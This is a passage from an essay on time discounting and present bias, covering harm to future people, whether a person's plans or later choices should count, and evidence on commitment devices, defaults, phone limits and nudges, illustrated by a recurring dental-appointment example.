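For harm to oneself, the steady-rate standard is the hardest of the three to defend. The choice between neutrality and permissivism depends on whether a preference can be irrational because of what is preferred, and the food poisoning case suggests that it can. A neutralist can therefore tell the patient who cancels that 12 units of pain are worse than 10, but a permissivist can only point out that the patient had booked, which doesn't settle whether booking or cancelling reflects what is good for the patient.

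### Harm to other people

The patient who cancels chose to do so, enjoyed the morning off, and will be the one who gets the toothache. When a council does nothing about traffic, today's drivers benefit, but some of the people who will die as a result have not been born yet. They did not agree to this and get little or nothing from it. Parfit's argument doesn't justify the council's choice either, because it relies on psychological connection to explain why people are specially concerned about themselves, and a councillor shares no more memories with a stranger alive today than with one alive in 2126.

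Discounting one's own future can increase what one owes to others. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung distinguishes time bias about oneself from time bias about other people, and observes that giving to charity usually reduces the giver's wellbeing in the distant future, not now. Her argument calls into question the morality of saving for one's distant future while millions of people are starving. People who say they care little about their own old age have an especially weak excuse for keeping the money.

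Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, made the classic objection to discounting in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on weakness of imagination. Because discounting compounds, its effect can become very large over time. The table gives the number of later deaths that count the same as one death now.

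| Pure discount rate per year | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 145 |
| 3% | 4.4 | 19 | 369 | 2.6 million |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a policy that saves one person today and kills 18 people a century from now counts as an improvement. A council that used the same rate in 1926 would have judged 19 deaths in 2026 to be about as bad as one death that year.

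#### Reasons for a positive rate

The best reason for discounting future deaths at all is that humanity may not survive to suffer them. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that people will still exist in 100 years, so a harm expected then deserves about 90 percent of its full weight. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a rate of 0.1 percent for this reason. Extinction risk alone can't justify the higher rates in the table. A rate of 1 percent would require humanity to have only a 37 percent chance of surviving the century, and a rate of 3 percent would require a chance of about 5 percent. In any case, this is discounting for risk, which Sidgwick allowed.

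A second defence of discounting is that neutrality would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. *Sooner the Better* attributes this argument to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose the present generation could give up 100 units of wellbeing to produce one extra unit every year for ever. With no discounting, the gains would exceed the loss after a century, and even a sacrifice of a million units would eventually be justified by the same gains. With a pure discount rate of 1 percent, all the future gains are worth exactly 100 units, so a larger sacrifice would not be justified.

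The worry is reasonable, but a discount rate is a strange way to address it. We could instead limit the share of its wellbeing that any generation must give up for later ones. Most people already accept a similar limit on aid to the poor abroad, and few of them conclude that a death matters less the farther away it happens. Such a limit also does little to justify causing harm. If the council's soot kills someone in 2090, the council is at fault for helping to kill them, not for giving too little.

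A third reason to give later harm less weight is that people have special ties to those close to them. Parents care more about their children than about descendants they will never meet, and most people think they are right to. These ties weaken over a few generations, but people's concern should not fall below what they owe any stranger. A 3 percent discount rate, by contrast, keeps reducing the weight of harm towards zero. Special ties also have more to do with whom people should help than with whom they may harm. For example, a father may feed his own child before his neighbour's, but he may not poison the neighbour's child to do it.

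#### Discounting money and discounting lives

Much of the confusion comes from not separating money from wellbeing. Greene quotes the philosopher John Broome, who points out that economists typically discount goods that people buy and sell, while philosophers are thinking of wellbeing, and that it is consistent to discount goods without discounting wellbeing.

The standard Ramsey formula shows how future money can be discounted even if everyone's wellbeing counts equally. The discount rate for money is ρ + η × g, where ρ is the pure rate, g is the growth rate of income, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose ρ is 0, η is 1 and income grows by 2 percent a year. The discount rate for money is then 2 percent. In 100 years, people will be about seven times as rich, so an extra dollar will do them only about 14 percent as much good as it does someone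 today. This reasoning does not apply to deaths, since dying at 30 is no smaller a loss for someone with a high income.

Interest can also make it cheaper to prevent a later death. If a treatment will cost $1 million in 100 years, a city that can earn 3 percent above inflation needs to set aside only about $52,000 today to pay for it. That is a good reason to budget the smaller amount, but the patient still counts as one person. If the city releases the soot and sets nothing aside, the patient dies, and interest the city never earned does not justify counting that death as one nineteenth of a death.

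## When a person's plans and later choices conflict, which should count?

The dental patient booked a treatment a month ahead and cancelled on the morning of the appointment. Temporal neutrality favours the booking. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) note in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that for more than half a century economists have judged what is good for people by what they choose. That standard alone doesn't settle this case, because the patient's two choices conflict.

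### Counting the plan

Economists who use the β, δ model often hold that the booking should count. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a fictitious period before anything happens, in which the person has nothing to decide and gives every later period equal weight. From that period, the treatment is worth 12 − 10, or +2, and staying at home is worth 0, so by this long-run criterion the patient should have gone.

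O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that such comparisons are "in principle problematic", because the person's preferences on different dates conflict. Some economists treat the person on each date as a separate self and apply a Pareto test, in which one outcome is better than another only if some self prefers it and no self prefers the other. The patient wants the treatment throughout the month before the appointment and, once the toothache starts, wishes they had had it. But on the morning of the appointment they would rather stay at home, and because of that one objection the test can't rank the two outcomes. For this reason, O'Donoghue and Rabin think the test is too strong.

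Economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Bernheim and Rangel point out that, under that assumption, a person who saved everything for the last day of life would pass the test even with no present bias, because any change would take something from the final self.

A patient may want to keep a dental appointment until the morning it is due, then prefer to skip it. The greater number of days on which they wanted to go is a weak reason to favour the plan, because on all those days the appointment was still some way off. A better reason is O'Donoghue and Rabin's view that present bias usually describes a self-control problem, in which people pursue immediate gratification day by day. That is plausible for many missed appointments, but it assumes the disputed point that the patient's preference that morning was a lapse.

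Critics call it unfair to let a person's earliest self decide for all the later ones. Caliendo and Findley (2014) answer in *Commitment and Welfare* that what the earliest self wants also passes the Pareto test if the problem has enough decision dates, sometimes as few as three. But other outcomes can pass it too. In the dental case, both going and staying at home pass.

Some failures are mistakes from every point of view. The naive patient from earlier kept postponing treatment until it was no longer worth having, but at every point, even on the first morning, would have chosen early treatment over none.

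### Counting only what no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel look for a standard that never overrules the person. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the treatment prevented 14 units of pain and the only alternative were no treatment, the patient would choose it both a month ahead and on the day, so it would count as better. When it prevents 12 units, the patient chooses it a month ahead but rejects it on the day, so neither option counts as better.

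The patient's choices would not conflict if "treatment chosen a month ahead" and "treatment chosen on the day" counted as different options. But Bernheim and Rangel argue that defining options this way would make the patient's choices useless to anyone else. A dentist deciding for the patient would be choosing between "treatment chosen by the dentist" and "no treatment chosen by the dentist", and the patient has never expressed a preference between those.

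They also prove that no other standard that respects every choice can rank more options than theirs does. Any other rule of the same kind would therefore leave the dental case undecided too.

The standard settles even fewer cases when it covers every way of arranging a decision. Suppose someone has a β of 0.95 and a δ of 1, with each period lasting a day, and can have 100 units of pleasure today or a larger pleasure in 30 days. By the long-run criterion, they should wait for anything above 100. If offered only these two options, they would wait for anything above about 105. Waiting is better by Bernheim and Rangel's standard only if the later pleasure exceeds about 466.

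The figure is so high because someone could add a temptation on every day in between. On day 29, the person would take an immediate pleasure slightly more than 95 percent as large as the final one rather than wait until day 30. Foreseeing this on day 28, they would settle for 95 percent of that smaller pleasure, and so on back to today, when they would settle for 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, of the final pleasure. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short periods their standard may help with brief procrastination but not with retirement.

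To get further, an adviser has to discard some of the person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel describe the case for discarding either the earlier choice or the later one. Some people would trust the booking, because the patient made it away from whatever causes lapses of self-control. Others would trust the cancellation, because people over-intellectualise an experience beforehand and appreciate it properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices cannot settle which to discard.

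They would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and this doesn't show that they want to be hit. A patient who cancels because they wrongly believe the tooth has healed makes the same kind of mistake. The patient in the original example understood the options, because they knew about the 10 units and the 12.

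Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices that settle everything at once and discarding decisions made in stages. Under this rule, a person's preferences at the very start determine which lifetime spending plan is best, which comes close to the long-run criterion. Only the first self can choose between plans that differ even slightly in first-day spending, because for every later self that day is already past. The rule does not resolve the dentist example, because a binding decision made a month ahead and one made on the day each settle everything at once, and they still conflict.

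### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say in their 2008 book *Nudge* that those who design choices should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein repeats this test word for word in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*. Neither version specifies when people make this judgement, and the patient's answer depends on when they are asked.

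| When the patient judges | What they compare | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | 7.5 units of discomfort with 9 of later pain | Go |
| On the morning | 10 units of discomfort with 9 of later pain | Stay at home |
| When the toothache starts | A treatment that would now be over with 12 units of pain to come | Should have gone |

Most people prefer their pain to be in the past, so the patient's last answer should not be treated as decisive, even though by then they know what the toothache is like. Someone with toothache might well wish they had been treated even if the treatment would have caused 15 units of discomfort, more than the toothache itself.

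Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control (quoted in Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*). The standard is therefore what an idealised version of the person would choose, rather than a judgement the person makes at any actual time.

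The dental patient knew all the facts and compared them correctly, so more attention, information or cognitive ability would not change the choice. The test's result therefore depends on what self-control means. If it means doing what one planned, the test favours the booking by definition. If it means acting on one's judgement at the time, a patient who sincerely decides that morning that the treatment isn't worth it has not lost control.

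### Is there a true preference to find?

Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for treating inconsistent choices as errors and working out what the person would have chosen without them. They think this approach rests on a mistaken picture of each person as an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They find no psychological evidence for such an agent.

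They accept that some mistakes are clear, such as a household paying more than it needs to for the same electricity. Other inconsistencies are harder to correct. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that one owns a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which figure is wrong.

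Infante and colleagues test the idea of a hidden preference by imagining Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if nothing determines how he should weigh health against enjoyment, perfect reasoning won't tell him which to choose. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front of the counter, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. He could settle on a fixed preference arbitrarily, but that would be no reason to think Joe had held it all along.

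A SuperReasoner at the dentist could compare 12 units with 10, but the units were only a convenience. Real patients have to weigh an hour of drilling and fear against a dull ache of uncertain length, and two perfect reasoners with the same feelings might reach different answers.

However, the argument shows only that people don't always have a true preference, not that they never do. Joe has no preference between cake and fruit that is independent of where they are on the counter. A patient who wants the treatment until the day it is due, and regrets each cancellation, gives an adviser more evidence of a true preference.

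Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. A patient who believes the treatment is worthwhile, intends to have it and then cancels is incoherent in this sense, whether or not they have an inner agent. But coherence alone does not favour the plan, because the patient could restore it either by going to the dentist or by deciding that the treatment isn't worthwhile.

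In *Escaping Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman also deny that people have a consistent set of preferences underlying their errors. They argue that people are still negotiating with themselves. If so, neither the booking nor the cancellation necessarily reveals a settled preference.

### When the planner is wrong

Counting the plan makes sense only if the planner understands what it involves. Suppose a patient discounts anything in the future by a quarter, and a treatment has a later benefit of 12 units. When booking a month ahead, they expect 10 units of discomfort, so they compare 7.5 with 9 and book. On entering the surgery, they remember that the treatment will really cause 13 units of discomfort, so they compare 13 with 9 and leave. Leaving is right even by the long-run criterion, because the discomfort of 13 exceeds the undiscounted benefit of 12.

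This is not a preference reversal in the sense used earlier, because the patient has remembered something relevant. But the appointment records, which may be all that a receptionist or a piece of software has, show the same booking and cancellation as before.

O'Donoghue and Rabin guard against this by defining the long-run perspective as what a person would want if fully informed. Under that definition, an actual booking is only evidence of the person's long-run perspective, and sometimes poor evidence.

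Plans also depend on the planner's circumstances. In the Amsterdam study, office workers' hunger affected which snacks they chose for the following week. Both the hungry and the full workers were planning ahead, so both sets of choices look like long-run judgements, yet they differ. When the snack was for an afternoon when they would be hungry, the workers who were hungry while choosing may well have had the better idea of how they would feel.

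People can also overestimate how well they will stick to their plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin remark that people repeatedly lack the willpower to give up smoking or tempting food, yet predict that they will have that willpower tomorrow. They do not test this claim.

Such overconfidence can make it harmful to follow a plan. Suppose a dentist can prevent a toothache that would cause 12 units of pain, either with one treatment that causes 10 units of discomfort or with 12 weekly sessions that cause half a unit each but work only if the patient finishes them. The patient chooses the sessions, expecting 6 units of discomfort in total, but gives up after eight. They have then had 4 units of discomfort and will still have the 12 units of toothache. An adviser who had doubted the plan and recommended the single treatment would have spared them 6 units.

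### Means and ends

Advisers who help people keep their plans often say that they are correcting people's means and leaving their ends alone. In *Future Imperfect*, Le Grand (2018) distinguishes means-related paternalism, which accepts a person's aims and corrects mistakes in pursuing them, from ends-related paternalism, which replaces those aims with someone else's idea of a good life. He thinks psychological evidence can justify correcting means, because it can show that people are failing to get what they want, but that it cannot show that they want the wrong things.

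Le Grand applies this to Jane, an 18-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes. If she doesn't know how large the health risk is, the government should tell her and let her decide. If she knows the risk but gives less weight to her later life, he sees little reason to call her weighting wrong. His case for intervening is that an 18-year-old can hardly imagine being 65 with a life-threatening disease, so she misjudges how bad it would be.

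By that standard, a patient who has had a bad toothache before and still cancels a dental appointment may have made no error. Le Grand doubts that hyperbolic discounting alone justifies intervention, because he is unsure whether being inconsistent over time makes a person's life worse.

In the dental example it does, by 2 units, and this exposes a difficulty with the distinction between means and ends. Le Grand supposes that most people aim for the greatest wellbeing over their whole lives. Giving a pain less weight because it comes later is a mistake about means for anyone with that aim, but it is part of the end for someone who aims to favour the present. An adviser who promises to correct only mistakes about means therefore still has to find out the patient's end before judging the cancellation.

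Le Grand also suggests treating the present and future selves as two parties to a bargain, with the government bargaining on behalf of the future self. Jane's present self would not give up smoking for nothing, so the government might pay her to stop now and recover the money by taxing her later.

A similar bargain would work for the dental patient. Suppose that, if they attend, they get a treat worth 5 units that day in exchange for 5 units of pleasure later. On the day, going is now worth −10 + 5 + 0.75 × (12 − 5), or +0.25, so the patient goes. A month ahead, they also prefer this arrangement to staying at home. The later self gives up 5 units of pleasure to escape 12 units of pain. The patient now chooses to go on both occasions, so the conflict disappears without anyone deciding which self was right.

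### Does endorsing the plan settle the question?

Many people would say they want help keeping their appointments. Trout, in *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?*, argues that such help is not paternalistic, because paternalism means interfering with people against their will. Someone may want a pastry every morning and also want to retire with more money. According to Trout, that person also has a second-order desire (a desire about their own desires and abilities) to have the willpower to save. A measure that helps them save serves their long-term goals and is not against their will in any relevant sense. Similarly, Sunstein says that respecting people's wish not to choose at all is the opposite of paternalism.

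Trout's argument depends on how broadly one reads "against their will". He notes that on a narrow reading, a measure is against someone's will if it interferes with any of their current desires. On a broad reading, it must conflict with everything they would say they want. Refusing to let the patient cancel is against their will only on the narrow reading, since even on the morning of the appointment they want a healthy tooth.

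Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking people which of their choices should count only invites them to make another choice. If they make it before the temptation arrives, they make it at a distance, just as they made the plan. A patient who says a week ahead that the booking should count is repeating the judgement that led them to book, so their answer can't show whether a judgement made at a distance is better than one made in the moment. Asking which of people's answers should count leads to a further choice, with no natural place to stop.

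The objection is sound, but it applies only to endorsements that people give in advance. Someone can also endorse a plan while breaking it. A patient who phones the clinic and says "I know I should come, but I can't face it" may only be saying so out of politeness. If they mean it, they judge the treatment worthwhile on both days and have failed to act on that judgement. Bernheim and Rangel allow for this case, because they would consider evidence that something prevented a person from doing what they wanted.

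A patient who books dental treatment and later cancels, saying it isn't worth it, has changed their mind. The decision to book should then count no more than the decision to cancel, unless the patient misjudged the treatment or the toothache when making one of them.

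## What helps people act on their long-run judgements, and by how much?

A patient who phones to cancel an appointment while admitting that they ought to come still believes in their plan but can't carry it out. Employers, banks and software designers have tried many ways of helping such people, from enrolling them in a pension automatically to blocking apps on their phones. Researchers can measure whether this help changes behaviour more easily than whether people wanted it. The best evidence that people wanted it is that they asked for it, paid for it, or kept it after trying it.

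### Saving without having to decide

Under Save More Tomorrow, a scheme designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. The sacrifice is still in the future when they agree to it. When the rise comes, their take-home pay doesn't fall, and the saving continues unless they act to stop it. Thaler and Benartzi (2001) argued in *Save More Tomorrow* that at least some people who save little are making a mistake and would welcome help.

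*Save More Tomorrow* (2004) reports that 78 percent of the employees who were offered the plan joined it, and 80 percent of those were still in it after their fourth pay rise. It also reports that members' saving rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of income over 40 months, while people who stayed out increased theirs by less or not at all. But employees chose whether to join, and those who did may have been readier to save.

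Many employers now make saving the default. Under automatic enrolment, new employees contribute to a pension unless they opt out. Auto-escalation also raises their contributions on set dates unless they opt out of the increases. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011. The policies covered only new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

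Early studies projected from the first year of employment, a method that suggests the automatic enrolment and auto-escalation policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 percent of income. When the researchers followed what happened to the money afterwards, the gain was 0.6 percent, or $300 a year instead of $1,300 for someone earning $50,000. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6 percent of income, and auto-escalation added only 0.2 percent at firms that already had automatic enrolment. At firms that introduced both together, saving rose by 0.8 percent of income.

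One reason is that employees who had to sign up for themselves caught up by raising their contributions faster than those whose employers enrolled them. Most of the increases under auto-escalation would have happened anyway.

Many people also opt out of the increases. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Earlier research put acceptance at about 85 percent, but mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Vanguard, a large pension administrator, reports acceptance of 60 to 63 percent in its plans. Even with Vanguard's figures, and the generous assumption that none of the extra increases would have happened otherwise, auto-escalation alone adds only 0.9 percent of income.

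Job changes undo much of the remaining effect. In Vanguard's plans, 29 percent of new employees leave within a year and 52 percent within three. Those who leave early may forfeit some of their employer's contributions, and if the next firm's plan uses auto-escalation, they start again at its lowest contribution rate. At the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, workers also cashed out 42 percent of pension balances when they left. The researchers cite a model in which present bias explains both why the default works and why people spend the savings once they are allowed to withdraw them.

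Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run estimate assumes that people who leave will behave the same way at every later employer. Still, large samples from elsewhere show similar rates of cashing out.

It is hard to say how many of these workers endorsed the result. Workers who stay enrolled may approve of saving or may never have got round to leaving, and those who cash out may be giving in to temptation or may need the money for rent between jobs. The members of Save More Tomorrow had at least agreed to the plan in advance, which most people enrolled by default never do.

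### Locking money away

People give clearer evidence of what they want when they ask a bank to restrict access to their own savings. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to offer an account that blocked withdrawals until clients reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the only reason to prefer it was the restriction on withdrawals.

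The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, of whom 202 (28 percent) opened one. A second group had a home visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a third group had no further contact. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a preference reversal over money were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. Theory predicts this for people who foresee their own present bias. Among men, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

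After a year, clients offered the account, including those who turned it down, had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than clients with no contact. That difference was 81 percent of what they had held at the start. Compared with clients who received only the home visit, the difference was 288 pesos, which was not statistically significant. However, clients offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely than those who received only the visit to increase their savings by at least a fifth.

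Half the accounts never received a second deposit, and only six of the 62 clients who chose a target amount reached it within the year. Clients who reached the end of their restriction seemed content with it, since all six who hit their target renewed the arrangement, as did 109 of the 110 whose chosen date arrived. But many of them probably had little to withdraw, since so many accounts held only the opening deposit.

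### Penalties that are too small

The account in the first Philippine experiment restricted withdrawals but did not require clients to keep depositing. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) describes a later experiment on the same island with an account that required regular deposits. Clients agreed to a weekly or fortnightly schedule and chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they broke it.

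The study covered 913 people on low incomes. Half received the offer, and 27 percent of those accepted. By the date people had set for their savings goal, about 130 days later on average, the group with the offer had saved 429 pesos more than a control group, after any penalties. John also offered a quarter of the sample the earlier type of account, which raised savings by 148 pesos.

Yet 55 percent of those who took the deposit schedule failed to keep to it and paid a penalty of between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of them failed right after opening the account, so few of them had built up any savings. The average gain came from a minority who saved a lot.

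John's explanation is that people chose penalties too small to hold them to the plan. For example, suppose the dental patient, whose β is 0.75, believes it will be 0.8 on the day. Without a penalty, they expect to stay at home, because the 10 units of discomfort from going would outweigh the toothache, discounted to 0.8 × 12, or 9.6. A penalty worth 0.6 units would raise the discounted harm of staying at home to 0.8 × 12.6, or 10.08, so they sign, expecting to go. On the day, the discounted harm is only 0.75 × 12.6, or 9.45, so they stay at home, get the toothache and pay the penalty as well.

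A patient who knew their β was 0.75 would choose a bigger penalty or refuse the contract. John's data fit this. People whose answers suggested they understood their present bias were less likely to open the account, but those who did open it chose higher penalties and failed less often. Most people either stopped at once or finished, whereas bad luck, such as a lost job or an illness, would have led them to stop at various points.

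Failure is common with other commitment devices too. John's review of the field includes the following.

| Commitment | Share who took it up | What counted as success | Share of takers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers forfeit savings if they fail a nicotine test | 11% | Passing after six months | 34% |
| Gym members stake money on regular visits | 12% | Never missing 14 days in a row | 63% |
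| Patients prepay for visits about high blood pressure | About 14% | Attending at least one | 34% |
| Workers agree in advance to save a tax refund | 37% | Depositing it when it came | 43% |
| Drinkers choose pay that depends on a breath test | 32% when this cost them money | Passing the test | 63% |

A smoker who fails the test may still have smoked less for months, so failing does not necessarily mean being worse off. But given the numbers, it is hard to treat a signature on a commitment contract as proof that the contract suited the signer. J-PAL (2021), a research network that studies poverty, reviewed 12 randomised trials of commitment savings accounts and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

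### Paying to go to the gym less

Some people who sign commitment contracts may not understand them. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose either $80 with no conditions or $80 only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never be larger, so the only reason to choose it was to put pressure on oneself to go. Forty-nine percent chose it. When the target was 8 visits, 64 percent did, and when it was 16 visits, 32 percent did.

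The researchers then offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, even though few people need help staying away from a gym. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less.

They suspect that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth, or like to say yes. A small rate of error can create much of the apparent demand. Suppose 5 percent of people really want a contract and 10 percent of choices are mistakes. Then 14 percent of people will sign, about two thirds of them by mistake.

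Some randomly chosen members saw a record of their past gym visits and read that members tend to overestimate their future visits. This made them more aware of their present bias and less interested in the contracts for going more often. That is sensible, because someone who doubts they will manage 12 visits stands to lose the $80.

The contracts got people to exercise more. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went about 3.5 more times over the four weeks. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, even after counting the benefits of the exercise. Many missed the target and got nothing. Others put off going, then made more visits at the end than were worthwhile. A simple payment for every visit would have raised attendance as much at a lower cost to society.

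These losses are estimates from a model with an average β of 0.55, a much stronger present bias than the Berkeley students showed on their tedious tasks. On average, the members believed their β was 0.84. People who underestimate their present bias this much have the most to gain from a commitment but are not in a good position to choose one.

### Time limits on phones

The case for commitment is stronger when people can try it, adjust it and give it up. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Everyone installed an app that recorded their screen time, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before the temptation arrived. In most versions, they could not override it immediately.

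Over 12 weeks, a feature that let people set limits on their own use reduced their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. The researchers paid nobody to set a limit, but 78 percent of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

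This is about the best evidence of endorsement for any of these methods. Confusion like that seen at the gym is less likely, because people renewed the decision day after day, and those who used the limits also tended to say they wanted to cut down. They reported that their screen time had moved closer to their ideal, and that they less often used their phones for longer than they intended.

Another randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted. Their daily use was still 19 minutes below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes below it in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore seems to weaken the habit.

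Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent, comes from poor self-control, meaning it exceeds what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. This is about twice the 16 percent effect of the limits measured in the experiment, because in the model each evening of overuse strengthens the habit and so increases use on later days. The 31 percent estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits form and fade, as well as on the experimental results.

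People vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones. Unlike a uniform limit, an optional one lets people who want help choose it without getting in the way of the many who are content.

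Spending less time on the apps improved people's wellbeing only slightly. The payments raised a combined measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and the limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. People can therefore endorse a change that makes little difference to how they feel, at least over a few weeks.

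The results may not carry over to the limits built into most phones. Participants set their limits with guidance from the surveys, to match the screen time they had called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Apple's and Google's tools also let users override a limit immediately, whereas some people in the experiment had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before they could extend one. If the urge to use an app fades within minutes, even a short wait makes the decision about the near future instead of the present, and people may decide more calmly. They can still continue if they have a good reason. Researchers don't yet know how long a wait works best.

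The experiment also took place in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos filled so many feeds.

### Why estimates for nudges range from large to almost nothing

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how well nudges such as defaults, reminders and changes to the layout of options work in general. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), they pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium effect.

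They also found moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartos, Stanley and colleagues (2022) argued in a reply, published as a *PNAS Letter*, that this bias should have been the main finding. When they applied their own correction for it, the average effect fell to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges are effective.

Selective publication can make a small effect look like one of about 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose a nudge really shifts behaviour by 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. Chance will typically move their estimates by about 0.2 in either direction. An estimate has to exceed about 0.39 to be positive and statistically significant, and only about 7 percent of the trials will produce one that large. If journals publish only those trials, the published average will be about 0.48. With 5,000 people in each group, an estimate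 of 0.04 is enough for significance, so nearly every trial gets published and the average stays close to the true 0.1.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analysed all 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The trials involved more than 23 million people and were included whether or not they had worked. On average, a nudge increased the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a similar set of trials from academic journals. The academic trials were much smaller, and DellaVigna and Linos calculate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, could account for the whole gap.

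The government figure is probably the better guide to what a new letter or reminder will achieve. At 1.4 points, the effect was still clearly above zero, and it can be worthwhile when a letter costs almost nothing and goes to a million people.

An average across many nudges is a poor guide to how well a particular one works, though. Automatic enrolment in a pension and a reworded envelope are both called nudges but have little else in common, and defaults are among the few nudges that can reasonably be expected to have large effects on behaviour. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised the 0.43 figure and meta-analysis more broadly, and stressed that it had chosen this example because it was typical. The corrected figure of 0.04 has the same limitation, since an average close to zero could include a few nudges that work well and many that do nothing.

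These averages also measure only whether people did what the designers of the nudge wanted. Someone who pays a fine sooner after a reminder might be grateful for the reminder or annoyed by it, and the payment counts as a success either way.

### Points that bring the future forward

Designers can also use software to try to change what people feel they gain today. In *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2019) awarded points for each step of a task so that the step with the best immediate reward was also the best in the long run.

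The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines learn from rewards. A step earns points equal to the value of the person's situation after the step minus its value before. The value of a situation is the best total outcome the person can still reach from it, with no discounting.

On the morning of the appointment, the dental patient's best option is to go and accept 10 units of discomfort, so the starting value is −10. If they go, nothing bad remains, so the value rises to 0 and they earn 10 points. If they stay at home, they face 12 units of toothache, so the value falls to −12 and they lose 2 points.

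| | Discomfort today | Points today | Total today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dentist | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Stay at home | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Going now looks better by 2 units even to someone who cares only about today, which is exactly the long-run advantage of the treatment. The scheme does not bribe the patient to go, because both choices earn 10 points in the end. Someone who stays at home gets 12 points once the toothache has passed, because their value then returns to 0. The points affect the timing of the consequences the patient feels, but not which choice is better overall.

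In four increasingly realistic experiments, people given points made better decisions faster, procrastinated less and were more likely to finish their work on time. However, the researchers chose the tasks, so the results show that points can help people complete work set by someone else, but not whether people would keep using them for their own goals.

The method also needs a good estimate of the later harm. If the software's estimate is 12 units of pain but the toothache will cause only 8, the points will steer the patient towards the treatment, which is the worse choice because it causes 10 units of discomfort. The points also have to matter to the person, since a patient who doesn't care about a score will still compare 10 with 9.

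### Talking to an older self

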